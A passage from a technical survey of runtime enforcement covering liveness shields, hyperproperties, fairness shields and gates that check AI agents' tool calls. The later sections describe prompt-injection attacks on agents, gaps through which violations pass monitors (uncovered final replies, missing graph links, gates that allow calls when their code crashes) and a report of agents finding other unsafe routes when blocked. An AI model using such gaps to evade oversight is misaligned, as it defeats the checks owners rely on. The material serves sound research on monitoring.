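| Co-live | μ(a) − γ × (times the target has taken a in this state) |
| In a live group | μ(a) + γ × (visits since the target last took an action from the group) |
| Any other | μ(a) |

The visits in the third row are to states where the group is available. The shield sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ, rescales again and picks an action at random. The enforcement parameter γ determines how strongly the shield intervenes, and the owner can change it during the run.

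For example, suppose the target keeps returning to a state where it can either continue the migration (with probability 0.1) or do other work (with probability 0.9). Let θ be 0.05 and γ be 0.1. After ten visits without progress on the migration, the weights are 1.1 and 0.9, so the probability of continuing it has risen to 0.55. After 170 such visits, the probability of other work would be 0.9/18 = 0.05. The shield would then remove that option, and the target would have to continue the migration. With γ = 1, this would happen after 17 visits.

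Co-live actions work in the opposite direction. If the target installs a new version with probability 0.3 in some state and γ is 0.01, the probability reaches zero after at most 30 installs there. The shield can therefore enforce "from some time on, the target installs nothing more", which edit automata cannot enforce. It imposes a finite limit, much like the substitute rule "at most a hundred versions". As with WhyEnf's deadlines, the shield guarantees the liveness property by enforcing a stricter one. If a target would have stopped by itself after 31 installs, the shield may block the last one.

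Anand and colleagues proved that a run that starts in the winning region satisfies the property, with certainty if the game treats chance events as an opponent's choices and with probability 1 if it treats them as random. They measure interference by how much the shield changes the probabilities of the target's behaviour. For any fixed number of steps, owners can make this change as small as they like by choosing small enough values of γ and θ, if the target's behaviour could still lead to success. However, the target may then take much longer to reach its goal.

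They tested the shield on 383 randomly generated grids in which a robot collected rewards but had to keep returning to a goal region. They compared the shielded robot with one that made random moves more often. Over 100,000 steps, the shielded robot visited the goal region much more often while earning a similar average reward. Stronger enforcement increased the number of visits but reduced the reward, especially when the goal region was far from where the robot collected rewards.

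The comparison also shows that a guarantee of "eventually" reaching a goal can be weak. If every state is reachable from every other, a robot that gives every move some positive probability will visit the goal region infinitely often with probability 1, even without a shield, but the time between visits may be extremely long. In such cases the shield mainly makes the robot succeed more often.

A second test used a simulated lunar lander whose original policy landed it safely, but not necessarily on the landing pad. A safety shield could prevent crashes but could not ensure that the lander reached the pad. The liveness shield was meant to guide it there.

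### What the guarantees assume

These results depend on a correct model. Anand and colleagues need to know which states each action can lead to, though not the exact probabilities. Georgescu and colleagues state their requirements in the form

assumptions about the environment → guarantees by the system

If an assumption is false, the implication is true whatever the system does, and the guarantees no longer apply. One example is a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because it could cause an explosion. The model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

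Their shield checks for broken assumptions during the run. When it detects one, it pauses normal operation, weakens the assumptions to fit what has happened and computes a new shield. If no shield can satisfy the original guarantees under the weaker assumptions, it weakens the guarantees too. The system then continues under a requirement its owner did not write, although the repair procedure records its changes.

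Many goals also need a fairness assumption, which states that the environment will provide some opportunity infinitely often. For the migration job, one such assumption is that the new database keeps becoming available. Without it, the opponent can win by keeping the database offline forever. A fairness assumption sets no time limit, so it cannot support a guarantee that the job will finish by Friday. It is also a liveness property, so no finite observation can refute it. A checker that can detect methane and high water together still cannot establish that an unavailable database will never come back.

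Finally, the goal has to be reachable when the shield starts, and stay reachable if the owner adds new goals later. Anand and colleagues note that this assumption is common in robotics, where most robots can retrace their path to any relevant position. Software often cannot undo its actions so easily. If the target deleted the only copy of the user records before the shield was in place, no strategy can complete the migration.

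### Whether the target is still needed

If a monitor can guarantee the goal by itself, the target may seem unnecessary, because the owner could run the fallback server all the time or run the winning strategy directly.

The usual reply is that the monitor achieves a simpler or worse version of the goal. The fallback server can answer only 20 requests a minute, and its answers may be much less helpful than the target's. Bloem and colleagues similarly argue against replacing a circuit with its shield, because the formal requirements cover only a few critical properties, while the original design has many useful features that nobody has specified. Georgescu and colleagues found that fixed controllers computed from the specification were often far from optimal when they also had to earn rewards. Engineers have long used simple, dependable controllers to supervise more capable but unreliable ones.

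This reply is convincing when a poor result is much better than none, but it means that the formal guarantee covers only the poor result. Under the ten-second rule, serve(7) counts as an answer whether the user receives a careful response or a standard apology. If the apology is not good enough, the owner has to write a stricter rule, which the fallback server may no longer be able to satisfy.

The objection is stronger for goals that no simple action can meet. A monitor can delete a record or send a standard answer, but to guarantee that the target produces a better version of itself, the monitor would need to be able to write one. Liveness shields partly avoid this problem because they choose among actions that the target can already perform. They need a model of which actions lead to the goal, but not the skill to carry them out. A shield can make the target keep trying to write a better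 version, but it can guarantee success only if its model correctly predicts that enough attempts will produce one.

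## Requirements about many executions: equal treatment, secrecy and average performance

The equal-treatment rule compares two groups' average waits over all the runs the target might have, so no single run can break it. Many rules about secrecy and average performance also concern a whole set of runs. A monitor that follows one run at a time cannot enforce such rules exactly, though it may be able to enforce a substitute rule. Other mechanisms run extra copies of the target or compare several runs.

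### Two meanings of fairness

In scheduling, fairness means that anyone who keeps asking for a resource gets it again and again. This is a liveness property of a single trace, as are the related requirements of guaranteed service and starvation freedom (Clarkson and Schneider, *Hyperproperties*, 2009). A target can be fair in this sense while serving group A immediately and making every member of group B wait an hour.

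A frequency rule for equal treatment compares what happened to two groups of users, for example their average waits. A counterfactual rule compares what happened to one user with what would have happened if that user had belonged to the other group. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties*, Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022) study a counterfactual rule for two processes that share a resource. If the processes swap roles, the grants must swap too.

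A target can satisfy either rule and break the other. If group B's requests take longer to answer, a target that ignores group membership satisfies the counterfactual rule but gives B longer average waits. A target that favours A every morning and B every afternoon may give both groups the same average wait, but it breaks the counterfactual rule because each user's wait depends on their group.

### Properties of sets of traces

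A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. A program satisfies it if the set of all the program's traces is one of those sets. Like Alpern and Schneider, Clarkson and Schneider use only infinite traces. An ordinary property P corresponds to the hyperproperty that consists of all subsets of P.

Their versions of safety and liveness replace the finite prefix with a finite set M of finite traces. An observer could collect such a set by running the program for a while, restarting it and running it again. Let M ≤ X mean that every trace in M is a prefix of some trace in X. A hyperproperty H is a safety hyperproperty if

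∀X ∉ H ∃M ≤ X ∀Y: M ≤ Y ⇒ Y ∉ H

and a liveness hyperproperty if

∀M ∃X: M ≤ X and X ∈ H

where X and Y are sets of infinite traces. Under a safety hyperproperty, every violating program has a finite collection of partial runs that proves the violation. Under a liveness hyperproperty, no such collection proves anything, because longer runs and additional runs could still make the program comply. Clarkson and Schneider proved that every hyperproperty is the conjunction of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty.

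If k traces are always enough to prove a violation, H is a k-safety hyperproperty. For example, suppose a program stores a secret in k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and must never output all k shares across its runs. Each of k runs might output a different share, in which case all k traces are needed to prove the violation.

Average performance can be a requirement on one run or on all of them. "The mean response time in each execution is below one second" is an ordinary property. "The mean response time over all executions is below one second" is a liveness hyperproperty, because however slow the observed runs were, the program might have another run with enough quick answers to bring the mean down. The same argument applies to the equal-treatment rule, since other runs could cancel any gap between the groups. No finite number of test runs can therefore refute it. (A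 goal stated as an expected score is also a requirement on all possible runs.)

### Two acceptable traces that reveal a secret

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that may tell other people when its owner is free, but not why the owner is busy. Two of its traces might be

busy(Monday, staff meeting), offer(Tuesday)

busy(Monday, job interview), offer(Wednesday)

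Suppose the owner is free on Tuesday and Wednesday in both traces. Each trace is acceptable alone, because the assistant offers a free day and mentions no reason. But if the assistant always behaves this way, anyone who knows that can infer from an offer of Wednesday that the owner has a job interview. The pair breaks a 2-safety hyperproperty, which requires that traces with the same public inputs and the same free days produce the same offer.

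Pandey and colleagues proved that a monitor that judges traces one at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of such a rule. A program with only one trace always complies, because a trace cannot conflict with itself. Flagging any trace would therefore be a false alarm for a program that has only that trace, so the monitor can never flag anything.

Randomness makes detection harder still. An assistant that chooses between free days by tossing a coin can produce both traces without revealing anything. Such programs should instead be required to make the probability of each offer independent of the reason. Even a monitor that compares runs then needs many of them and gets only statistical evidence.

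### How halting can create a leak

Removing traces from a program never makes it violate an ordinary property, but Schneider pointed out that it can make the program violate secrecy. In the set of all conceivable traces, every value of a public x occurs with every value of a secret y, so x reveals nothing about y. A subset of those traces may contain only runs in which x equals y, and then x reveals y.

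Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that arbitrarily chooses to output 0, 1 or a secret bit h. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever h is. If only the traces in which the program chooses to output h remain, the output reveals the secret.

A well-meaning monitor can cause the same problem. Suppose the owner adds the rule "never output the value of the secret bit", and the monitor halts the program just before any output that equals h:

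| Secret bit | Attempted output | Visible output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

Every visible output is now the opposite of the secret, so anyone who knows the rule can work out h.

Coenen and colleagues note that an attacker may learn something just from the fact that the execution stopped. For example, if a monitor halts the scheduling assistant only when the owner has a job interview, the halt reveals that the owner has one.

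Clarkson and Schneider proved that removing whole traces never breaks a safety hyperproperty. But a monitor that halts a program replaces a trace with a shorter one, which the program might not otherwise have produced. This can break a secrecy rule if the rule counts an early stop as a visible difference, though some definitions of secrecy ignore early stops.

### Stricter rules for single traces

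Some of these requirements have a stricter substitute that a single trace can violate. One example is Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file, which blocks a message whether or not its content depends on the file. The equivalent for the scheduling assistant would be to block every offer after the assistant has read why its owner is busy. This prevents the leak, but an assistant that reads the full calendar could then make no offers.

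A more selective approach is to attach labels to secret data and follow them through the program. This catches a program that copies the words "job interview" into a message. It misses the leak in the two traces above, because "Wednesday" is not secret and the secret reason only influenced which day the program chose. Tracking such influences too would catch the leak, but according to Pandey and colleagues, it would also block nearly every disclosure after the program reads the secret.

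*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) uses label checks in a small programming language for AI agents. It gives a computer-checked proof that no agent written in the language can cause forbidden information flows. Like all label-based methods, the approach relies on correctly labelled data.

A monitor can also guarantee a requirement on an average by enforcing a stricter rule on each execution. If no answer ever takes more than a second, the mean over all executions cannot exceed a second. If every user waits between four and five seconds, the average waits of two groups cannot differ by more than one second. To enforce that rule, the monitor would have to hold an answer that was ready after one second until the fourth second, and it would need a fallback server for late answers.

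### Running several copies of the program

Devriese and Piessens (2010), in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, describe a way to prevent leaks without blocking harmless programs. The mechanism runs one copy of the program for each level of secrecy. With two levels, public and secret, it follows these rules:

- The public copy receives a default value in place of each secret input.
- Only the public copy can produce public outputs.
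- The secret copy receives all the inputs, but only its secret outputs take effect.

Their example is a script on a webmail page that sends the text of the user's email to an outside server. The public copy contacts the server but has the value "undefined" in place of the text. The secret copy has the text, but the mechanism discards its message to the server. If the program asks the user a public question, the secret copy waits for the public copy to receive the answer and reuses it, so the user sees the question only once.

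The scheduling assistant's public copy would make the offer. Its input would show that Monday is busy but not why, so the offer would be the same whatever the reason. The public copy is an alternative execution, and Schneider's monitors have no information about such executions.

Devriese and Piessens proved two theorems for a simple deterministic language. The first is soundness, meaning that public outputs never depend on secret inputs, whatever the program does. If the public copy always runs first, this also rules out leaks through timing or failure to terminate. The second is a form of transparency. If a program has no leaks and its run terminates, every output channel carries the same values as under ordinary execution, although the order of outputs on different channels may change.

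Both theorems assume that somebody has assigned the right level to each input and output. Termination matters because if a harmless program runs forever, the public copy never finishes and the secret copy never starts. A leaky program keeps running but behaves differently. In the webmail example, the server receives a message containing the default value.

The main drawback is the extra computation. In tests with two levels on a dual-core computer, running the copies one after the other usually at least doubled the running time. Running them in parallel added 2–25% to the time in most benchmarks and 50–100% to memory use. A program that spent most of its time waiting for input and output ran faster, because the copies could wait simultaneously. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) concludes that transparent methods are still impractical for many systems. It also proves that any secure and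 transparent mechanism can be converted into one that runs multiple copies, with only a polynomial slowdown.

The same technique could enforce a counterfactual rule about equal treatment. If each user's group is a secret input and the public copy decides who goes first, the decision cannot depend on the group label. The decision can still depend on a postcode closely correlated with the group, unless the owner makes the postcode secret too. The groups' average waits may also differ.

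### Monitors that compare runs

Coenen and colleagues built monitors that enforce a rule on several traces at once. In the simpler case, a fixed number of runs, n, take place side by side. The monitor combines them into one trace in which each step records what happens in all n runs. The hyperproperty then becomes an ordinary property of the combined trace, so the monitor can solve a game like those used for shields. It takes over if the program's next outputs would take the game out of the winning region.

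Runs often come one after another instead, like the daily uploads of a fitness tracker, with no limit on their number. The monitor can no longer change a finished run, and its choices in the current run may make a later one impossible to correct. Coenen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a rule is enforceable in this setting. A monitor can still complete the current run to fit all the earlier ones, if such a completion exists, but it cannot guarantee that the next run will have one.

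Their algorithms need rules of the form "for all traces π and π′, …", and the monitor must be able to recognise from a prefix that it can no longer guarantee the rule. A rule that requires a particular run to exist does not qualify, because at any point that run could still occur later.

The symmetry rule was tested on an implementation of the bakery protocol, Lamport's method for sharing a resource between processes. Solving the game took 313 seconds for two traces, and the construction produced no result within two hours for more than two. Once the game was solved, the monitor could process a pair of traces with 10,000 steps each in about 0.15 seconds.

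The monitor never intervened on randomly generated pairs of runs, because random inputs are unlikely to produce a pair in which the processes swap roles. When the experimenters generated such pairs deliberately, the monitor had to intervene every time. A monitor that only waits for comparable runs may therefore find no violations in a program that treats the two processes unequally.

### Long-run averages and fixed windows

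*Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) extends safety and liveness to properties that give each infinite trace a value, such as a response time, instead of a yes or no. It uses an imaginary "ghost monitor" that tracks which values are still possible after each observation. A property is a safety property if the ghost monitor can eventually reject every wrong claim of the form "the value is at least v". It is a liveness property if there is always some wrong claim of this form that the ghost monitor can never reject.

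The minimum response time is a safety property in this sense, because a single answer after two seconds refutes the claim that the minimum is at least three seconds. For the maximum, finite observations can refute upper bounds instead of lower bounds. For example, one wait of twenty seconds refutes the claim that the maximum is at most ten. Finite observations can't refute either kind of bound on the long-run average, which could still take any value from zero to infinity.

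For example, suppose the first thousand requests wait two seconds each and all later ones wait four seconds. The running average is 2 seconds after a thousand requests and 3.998 seconds after a million, but the long-run average is exactly 4 seconds. It would still be 4 seconds if the first billion requests had waited two seconds each.

By contrast, a limit on an average over a fixed window can be a safety property. For example, suppose the first 100 requests must wait at most five seconds on average. An execution violates this rule as soon as their waits total more than 500 seconds, and is certain to satisfy it once the target has served all 100 within that total. As with the ten-second rule, a monitor needs a fallback server to enforce it.

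An owner who cares about the whole run could instead use a discounted average, which gives each request less weight than the one before. If waits have an upper limit, a long enough prefix of the run determines this average to within a small error. Henzinger and colleagues proved that a monitor with finitely many states can track values of this kind to any required precision.

### Fairness shields

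*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) uses fixed windows to enforce equal treatment by classifiers that accept or reject people one at a time. For each person, the shield receives their group, the classifier's recommendation and the penalty for overruling it, then makes the final decision. After T people, the acceptance rates of the two groups must differ by at most κ in every run. The algorithm finds the shield that guarantees this with the lowest expected penalty.

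It works backwards from the end of the window. Let v(τ) be the lowest expected future cost after history τ. At the end, v(τ) is 0 if the gap is at most κ and infinite otherwise. At earlier points,

v(τ) = Σₓ θ(x) · min{v(τ, x, follow), v(τ, x, overrule) + c}

where θ(x) is the probability that the next person, recommendation and cost are x, and c is the cost of overruling. An infinite value means that the shield can no longer guarantee fairness, so it avoids decisions that lead there. The algorithm needs only four counts, the numbers of people seen and accepted in each group, so the computation takes polynomial time. If the estimate of θ is inaccurate, the shield may overrule more often than necessary, but the fairness guarantee still holds.

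Cano and colleagues tested shields on four standard datasets (Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and Bank Marketing) with classifiers from five training methods, four of them designed to improve fairness. In windows of 100 people, the unshielded classifiers exceeded the permitted gap in 44% of cases. For equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates only among people who should be accepted, they exceeded it in 65% of cases in windows of 75 people. The shielded classifiers never exceeded the permitted gap at the end of a window.

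With κ = 0.1, shields for acceptance rates reduced average accuracy by less than nine percentage points for every dataset and training method. Shields for equal opportunity reduced it by about 2 to 60 points.

Fairness in each window does not guarantee fairness overall. Suppose the first window has one person from group A and 99 from group B, and the classifier rejects them all. The second has 99 from A and one from B, and the classifier accepts them all. The gap between the groups' acceptance rates is zero in each window, but over both windows the classifier has accepted 99 of 100 people from A and one of 100 from B.

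One solution is to compute a new shield for each window, taking the earlier decisions into account. In tests with ten windows of 50 people, these shields kept the cumulative gap within the limit at the end of every window in all runs. Reusing one shield kept the cumulative gap in acceptance rates within the limit at the end of every window in about 96% of runs. The recomputed shields have a formal guarantee only if enough people from both groups appear, and about half of the equal-opportunity runs did not meet this condition.

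### The equal-treatment rule for 100 requests

An owner could replace the equal-treatment rule with one that requires the average waits of groups A and B to differ by at most one second over the first 100 requests of each run. Suppose the target sends each request to a fast lane, where it waits 1 second, or a slow lane, where it waits 11 seconds. The monitor can change the lane and can rely on each group sending 50 requests. Each slow request adds 0.2 seconds to its group's average, so the groups' counts of slow requests may differ by at most five.

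Let a and b be the numbers of slow requests so far from A and B, and let r be the number of requests still to come from A. If B has had more slow requests, the monitor can still satisfy the rule exactly when

b − a ≤ r + 5

because the most it can do is send all r remaining requests from A to the slow lane and all the remaining ones from B to the fast lane.

Suppose the target always sends A to the fast lane and B to the slow lane, and the requests alternate, starting with A. After request 55, b is 27, a is 0 and r is 22, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. The monitor must therefore move request 56, which comes from B, to the fast lane. From then on, it must reverse every choice the target makes. By request 100, it has moved 23 requests from B to the fast lane and 22 from A to the slow lane. The average waits are 5.4 seconds for A and 6.4 for B.

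The monitor could avoid slowing anyone down by allowing only five slow requests from B. It would then have to intervene at request 12. If the fast lane had room for 95 requests, the averages would be 1 second for A and 2 seconds for B. Either way the monitor changes 45 requests, but strict transparency rules out intervening that early, because the target might still have corrected the imbalance itself.

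Because the monitor starts intervening late, one of requests 55 and 57 waits 1 second and the other 11, even though both come from group A and may be identical. The monitor does not compensate the 27 users from group B who have already been through the slow lane. From request 56 onwards, a user's lane depends entirely on their group, so the monitor satisfies the frequency rule by breaking the counterfactual rule.

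If the monitor does not know how many requests each group will send, it may have to intervene before the second group has even appeared. Cano and colleagues describe the extreme case in which everyone except the last person comes from group A. Group B's average would then be either 1 second, which allows at most nine of A's 99 requests to be slow, or 11 seconds, which allows at most nine to be fast. If the target alternates between the lanes and only A has sent requests, the monitor must intervene by request 20.

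### Intervening gradually

*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) proposes a way to avoid such abrupt changes. In its example, a website shows advertisements from two companies, and each company's share should stay between 40% and 60%. If the first company has had 40 of the first 100 advertisements, a shield that acts only at the limit must give it the next one, because otherwise its share would fall to 40/101, which is below 40%.

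An energy shield instead overrules decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the share moves away from the target. This probability could be, for example, 3(m − 0.5)², where m is the first company's share so far. The shield would then overrule a decision against that company with probability 3% if m is 0.4, and 27% if m is 0.2.

With suitable settings, the share stays within the tolerated range with high probability after an initial period, and its long-run average converges to the desired range. No prefix determines a long-run average, but the shield can still guarantee this convergence because it never stops correcting the decisions. Both guarantees assume that the original decisions are independent and have a fixed probability. They weaken if that probability changes, as it might whenever a self-updating target installs a new version.

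## Gates on AI agents' tool calls: what they guarantee and what happens to task success

An AI agent acts through tool calls. A language model writes a request, such as a transfer of 100 dollars to Bob, and ordinary software carries it out. A gate is a monitor that checks each proposed call before it takes effect and allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another. When a gate blocks a call, the agent usually receives a message explaining why and keeps running.

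Nobody can reliably predict which tool calls a language model will propose, but each call consists of a tool name and definite arguments, so a gate can check it without a model of the agent. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether an agent with a gate still completes its task.

### Rules about single calls and rules about history

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and a response. One of their examples guards an assistant that can make payments:

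```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent proposes a transfer to a family member, the gate lets it through. For any other recipient, the gate prompts the user to approve or cancel the transfer. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action or prompt the model to reconsider.

Some rules depend on what happened earlier. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a gate called FORGE that records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with a link wherever one event may have influenced another. Its rules are in Datalog, a database query language whose evaluation always finishes on a finite set of facts. One of them reads

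Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

FORGE blocks an action that sends something outside the organisation, such as an email, if the events that may have influenced the action include both untrusted text and secret data. It allows the same email if the agent has read only public documents. Another rule, similar to the tested-install rule, stops a coding agent from publishing code until a security scan has passed every recent edit.

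FORGE's guarantee holds only if the gate intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and the recorded facts are accurate. Unnecessary links in the graph only cause extra blocking, but a missing link can let a violation through. In one deployment, the gate did not cover the agent's final reply to the user, so it could not stop the agent from recommending a hotel that a planted text had promoted.

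### What a gate can enforce with exact predicates

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, worked out which policies such gates can enforce. In Ray's model, a gate has the history of actions that took effect, the proposed call, and the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, called predicates, such as whether a recipient is on an approved list. We assume for now that the answers are always correct.

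The gate's memory consists of finitely many states, a fixed number of data registers, and counters, including one per key, such as one per recipient. This is enough to enforce the rule "send nothing after the user revokes access" and, if a trusted clock supplies the date, a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient.

Ray considers policies on infinite traces. Call a prefix good if some continuation satisfies the policy, and bad otherwise. Transparency applies at every step, so if the trace the agent proposes satisfies the policy, the gate must release each action unchanged as it comes. Ray's theorem states that a deterministic gate can enforce a nonempty policy P, meaning one that at least one trace satisfies, if and only if

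- P is a safety property, and
- an automaton with the gate's kind of memory and the same predicates can recognise the good prefixes of P.

If both conditions hold, the gate can work like a truncation automaton, except that the agent keeps running after a block. The gate runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks only calls that would turn a good prefix into a bad one. The released trace therefore never has a bad prefix, and a trace that satisfies P passes unchanged.

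For the other direction, suppose a gate enforces P although P is not a safety property. Then some infinite trace x violates P even though, after every prefix of x, the agent could still go on to satisfy P. As in the argument of Hublet and colleagues, transparency therefore requires the gate to allow each action of x in turn. The gate then releases all of x, which violates P, so it does not enforce P after all.

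This step depends on the definition of soundness. Ray's written definition requires only that no released prefix be bad. Every prefix of x is good, so releasing x would not violate that definition, and a gate that allowed everything would count as enforcing any liveness property. The proof works under the usual definition, which requires an infinite released trace to satisfy P itself.

The gate also provides the automaton that the second condition requires. Because it is transparent, it releases every good prefix unchanged, and because it is sound, it blocks or changes something in every bad one.

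"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails the first condition. Consider an agent that proposes

pay, read, read, read, …

and never confirms. After each action a confirmation could still come, so the gate has to keep allowing them. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gate has to answer the call at once and cannot take the money back later. The every-request-served rule is out of reach for the same reason.

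Ray also proved that replacing calls does not make any more policies enforceable, although a good replacement may hinder the agent less than blocking the call.

Rule sets can also be hard to check before use. If rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no algorithm can decide for every rule set whether it would ever forbid anything. The problem can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory when counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed limits, as caps and quotas do.

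### When a judge decides whether an action is bad

Some predicates, such as whether an email contains personal information, have no exact test. For these, a gate can use a language model as a judge to score each call, then block calls that score above a threshold. The gate will stop some acceptable calls (false blocks) and let some violations through (misses). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false blocks.

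The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, gives the lowest possible rate of false blocks for any tolerated rate of misses when the judge's information is fixed. A gate's designer can improve on this limit only by giving the judge more informative evidence.

Small miss rates add up over a long run. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls, each of which is a violation with probability 10%, and the judge misses 5% of violations. If the calls are independent, the chance that at least one violation gets through is

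1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

An owner can set the threshold by conformal calibration on a sample of known violations. This keeps the average risk below a chosen limit, provided that violations in deployment resemble those in the sample. But the resulting threshold may block everything, as it did for all 23 judges that Ray tested with the limit set at 5%. The test used 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a security benchmark for agents, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were goals that an attacker might plant.

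The small sample is enough to explain that result. Each calibration used half of the 35 violations, which is fewer than the 19 examples the standard form of the method needs to certify a 5% limit, even for a judge that makes no mistakes. At the more informative 10% limit, Gemma-2-9B, one of the stronger judges, missed 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, found a similar trade-off in judges that read transcripts of finished runs. Two people labelled 120 runs by customer-service agents. In 11 of them the agent made a forbidden change to the database, and 55 were correct in every respect. The strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11 bad runs and failed 11 of the 55 correct ones. When Im added the policy document to its instructions, it failed all 11 bad runs but also 40 of the 55 correct ones. The policy made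 the judge stricter but no better at telling the two groups apart, whereas an ideal judge would never do worse with more information.

### Why runs without a gate may not predict runs with one

The easiest way to evaluate a gate is to apply it to recorded runs and count what it would have blocked. Ray shows with a two-step example why this can mislead. Two agents each propose an action that is a violation with probability ½, and the judge gives every action the same score. If the gate allows the first action, both agents always propose a harmless action next. If it blocks the first action, agent A proposes a harmless action, but agent B proposes another action that is a violation with probability ½.

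Recorded runs without a gate look identical for the two agents, as do the judge's scores, so the owner cannot tell from any number of ungated runs which agent they have. If the owner tolerates no violations, the gate has to block every first action, because the judge's scores carry no information, and half of those blocks are false. The gate can then allow agent A's second action, for an average of 0.5 false blocks per run, but it has to block agent B's as well, which doubles the average to 1.

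Ray then ran an agent with and without gates on 949 AgentDojo episodes in which planted text tried to redirect it. Two language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, served as judges:

| | No gate | 7B judge | 3B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | – | 12% | 78% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| User tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The gate with the 3B judge prevented most attacks, largely by blocking most calls. The gate with the 7B judge prevented fewer, and its effect was not statistically significant. In a paired comparison on 389 episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the 3B gate and 5 only with it. For the 7B gate, the counts were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changed what the agent did next. Ordinary variation between runs could also produce some of them, especially for the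 7B gate, where the two counts are close.

Recorded runs can also mislead because they may not contain the cases that matter. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate an airline's written policy into Datalog five times. They revised each version until it agreed with a judge on every decision in a set of runs recorded without the gate. On new tasks with the gate active, task success ranged from 67% to 100% across the five versions.

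Most of the failures came from rules that blocked legitimate cancellations. In the recorded runs, all three attempted cancellations were violations, so even a rule that blocked every cancellation would have matched the judge's verdicts.

### Gates that raised task success

The clearest measurements of task success come from τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and has to follow a written policy. Success depends mainly on whether the database ends in the correct state.

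Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied the airline tasks. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the policy forbids, such as cancelling a non-refundable booking. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. They added four gates, each a short program that checks a proposed change against the database. For example, one blocks a cancellation unless the fare, the timing, the insurance and the flights already taken make the booking eligible. The agent, GPT-4o-mini, did much better with the gates:

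| | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 tasks, 250 runs per condition | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Repeat with new random seeds, 750 runs per condition | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| The 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| The other 24 tasks | 46.7% | 51.7% |

The last two rows split the runs in the first row. The overall gain was 12.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0 to 21.2. The gain on the 24 tasks without a block was small and could be due to chance. The agent also became more consistent, with the estimated share of tasks on which all five attempts succeed rising from 8% to 26%.

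Most of the improvement came from the cancellation gate. All 161 of its blocks were correct by the benchmark's standard, since the reference solution avoids the same changes. The baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42 cases, so a rule written as an exact program can still be the wrong rule. The gates also allow a call if their own code crashes, which avoids some false blocks but makes soundness depend on the code never failing.

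Reddy and colleagues used the same tasks to write the gates and to test them, and when they repeated the test, they changed only the random seeds. Part of the benefit may come from the message that explains each refusal. With a stronger model, GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6% over 250 runs per condition, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

Palumbo and colleagues found smaller gains with three stronger models, each of which attempted every task four times. FORGE raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5% on the 50 airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on 114 retail tasks. The airline gain again came from cases where the gate intervened. Success rose from 38.6% to 69.7% for the 33 combinations of airline task and model in which FORGE blocked at least one call, and was 84.8% with and without FORGE for the other 117.

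### Gates that lowered task success or left it unchanged

The same system had the opposite effect on AgentDojo. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies against an agent whose only defence was a prompt that repeated the user's request. The stricter policy blocks any consequential call once the agent has read untrusted text. The more selective one checks whether the user asked for the call's specific effect and where the destination or target came from. With the prompt alone, 14.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks. The stricter policy reduced these figures to 0.6% and 33.2%, and the more selective policy reduced them to 0.9% and 62.5%.

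Wang and colleagues found a much smaller drop in task success for a simulated household robot. Their rules stopped it from carrying out any of the hazardous instructions in the test, while its success rate on safe instructions fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

A different kind of loss is known as the "verifier tax". In their survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) use the term for a study in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. They attribute this to agents finding other unsafe routes, and caution that the finding comes from a single study and needs independent replication.

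The original study supports a narrower conclusion. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, ran 2,970 episodes of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. They compared a plain agent with two versions in which the same model also planned each step and checked each proposed call. One of the checkers had the policy rules in its instructions. This table compares the plain agent with that version:

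| Model and tasks | Success: plain | Success: checked | Safe success: plain | Safe success: checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
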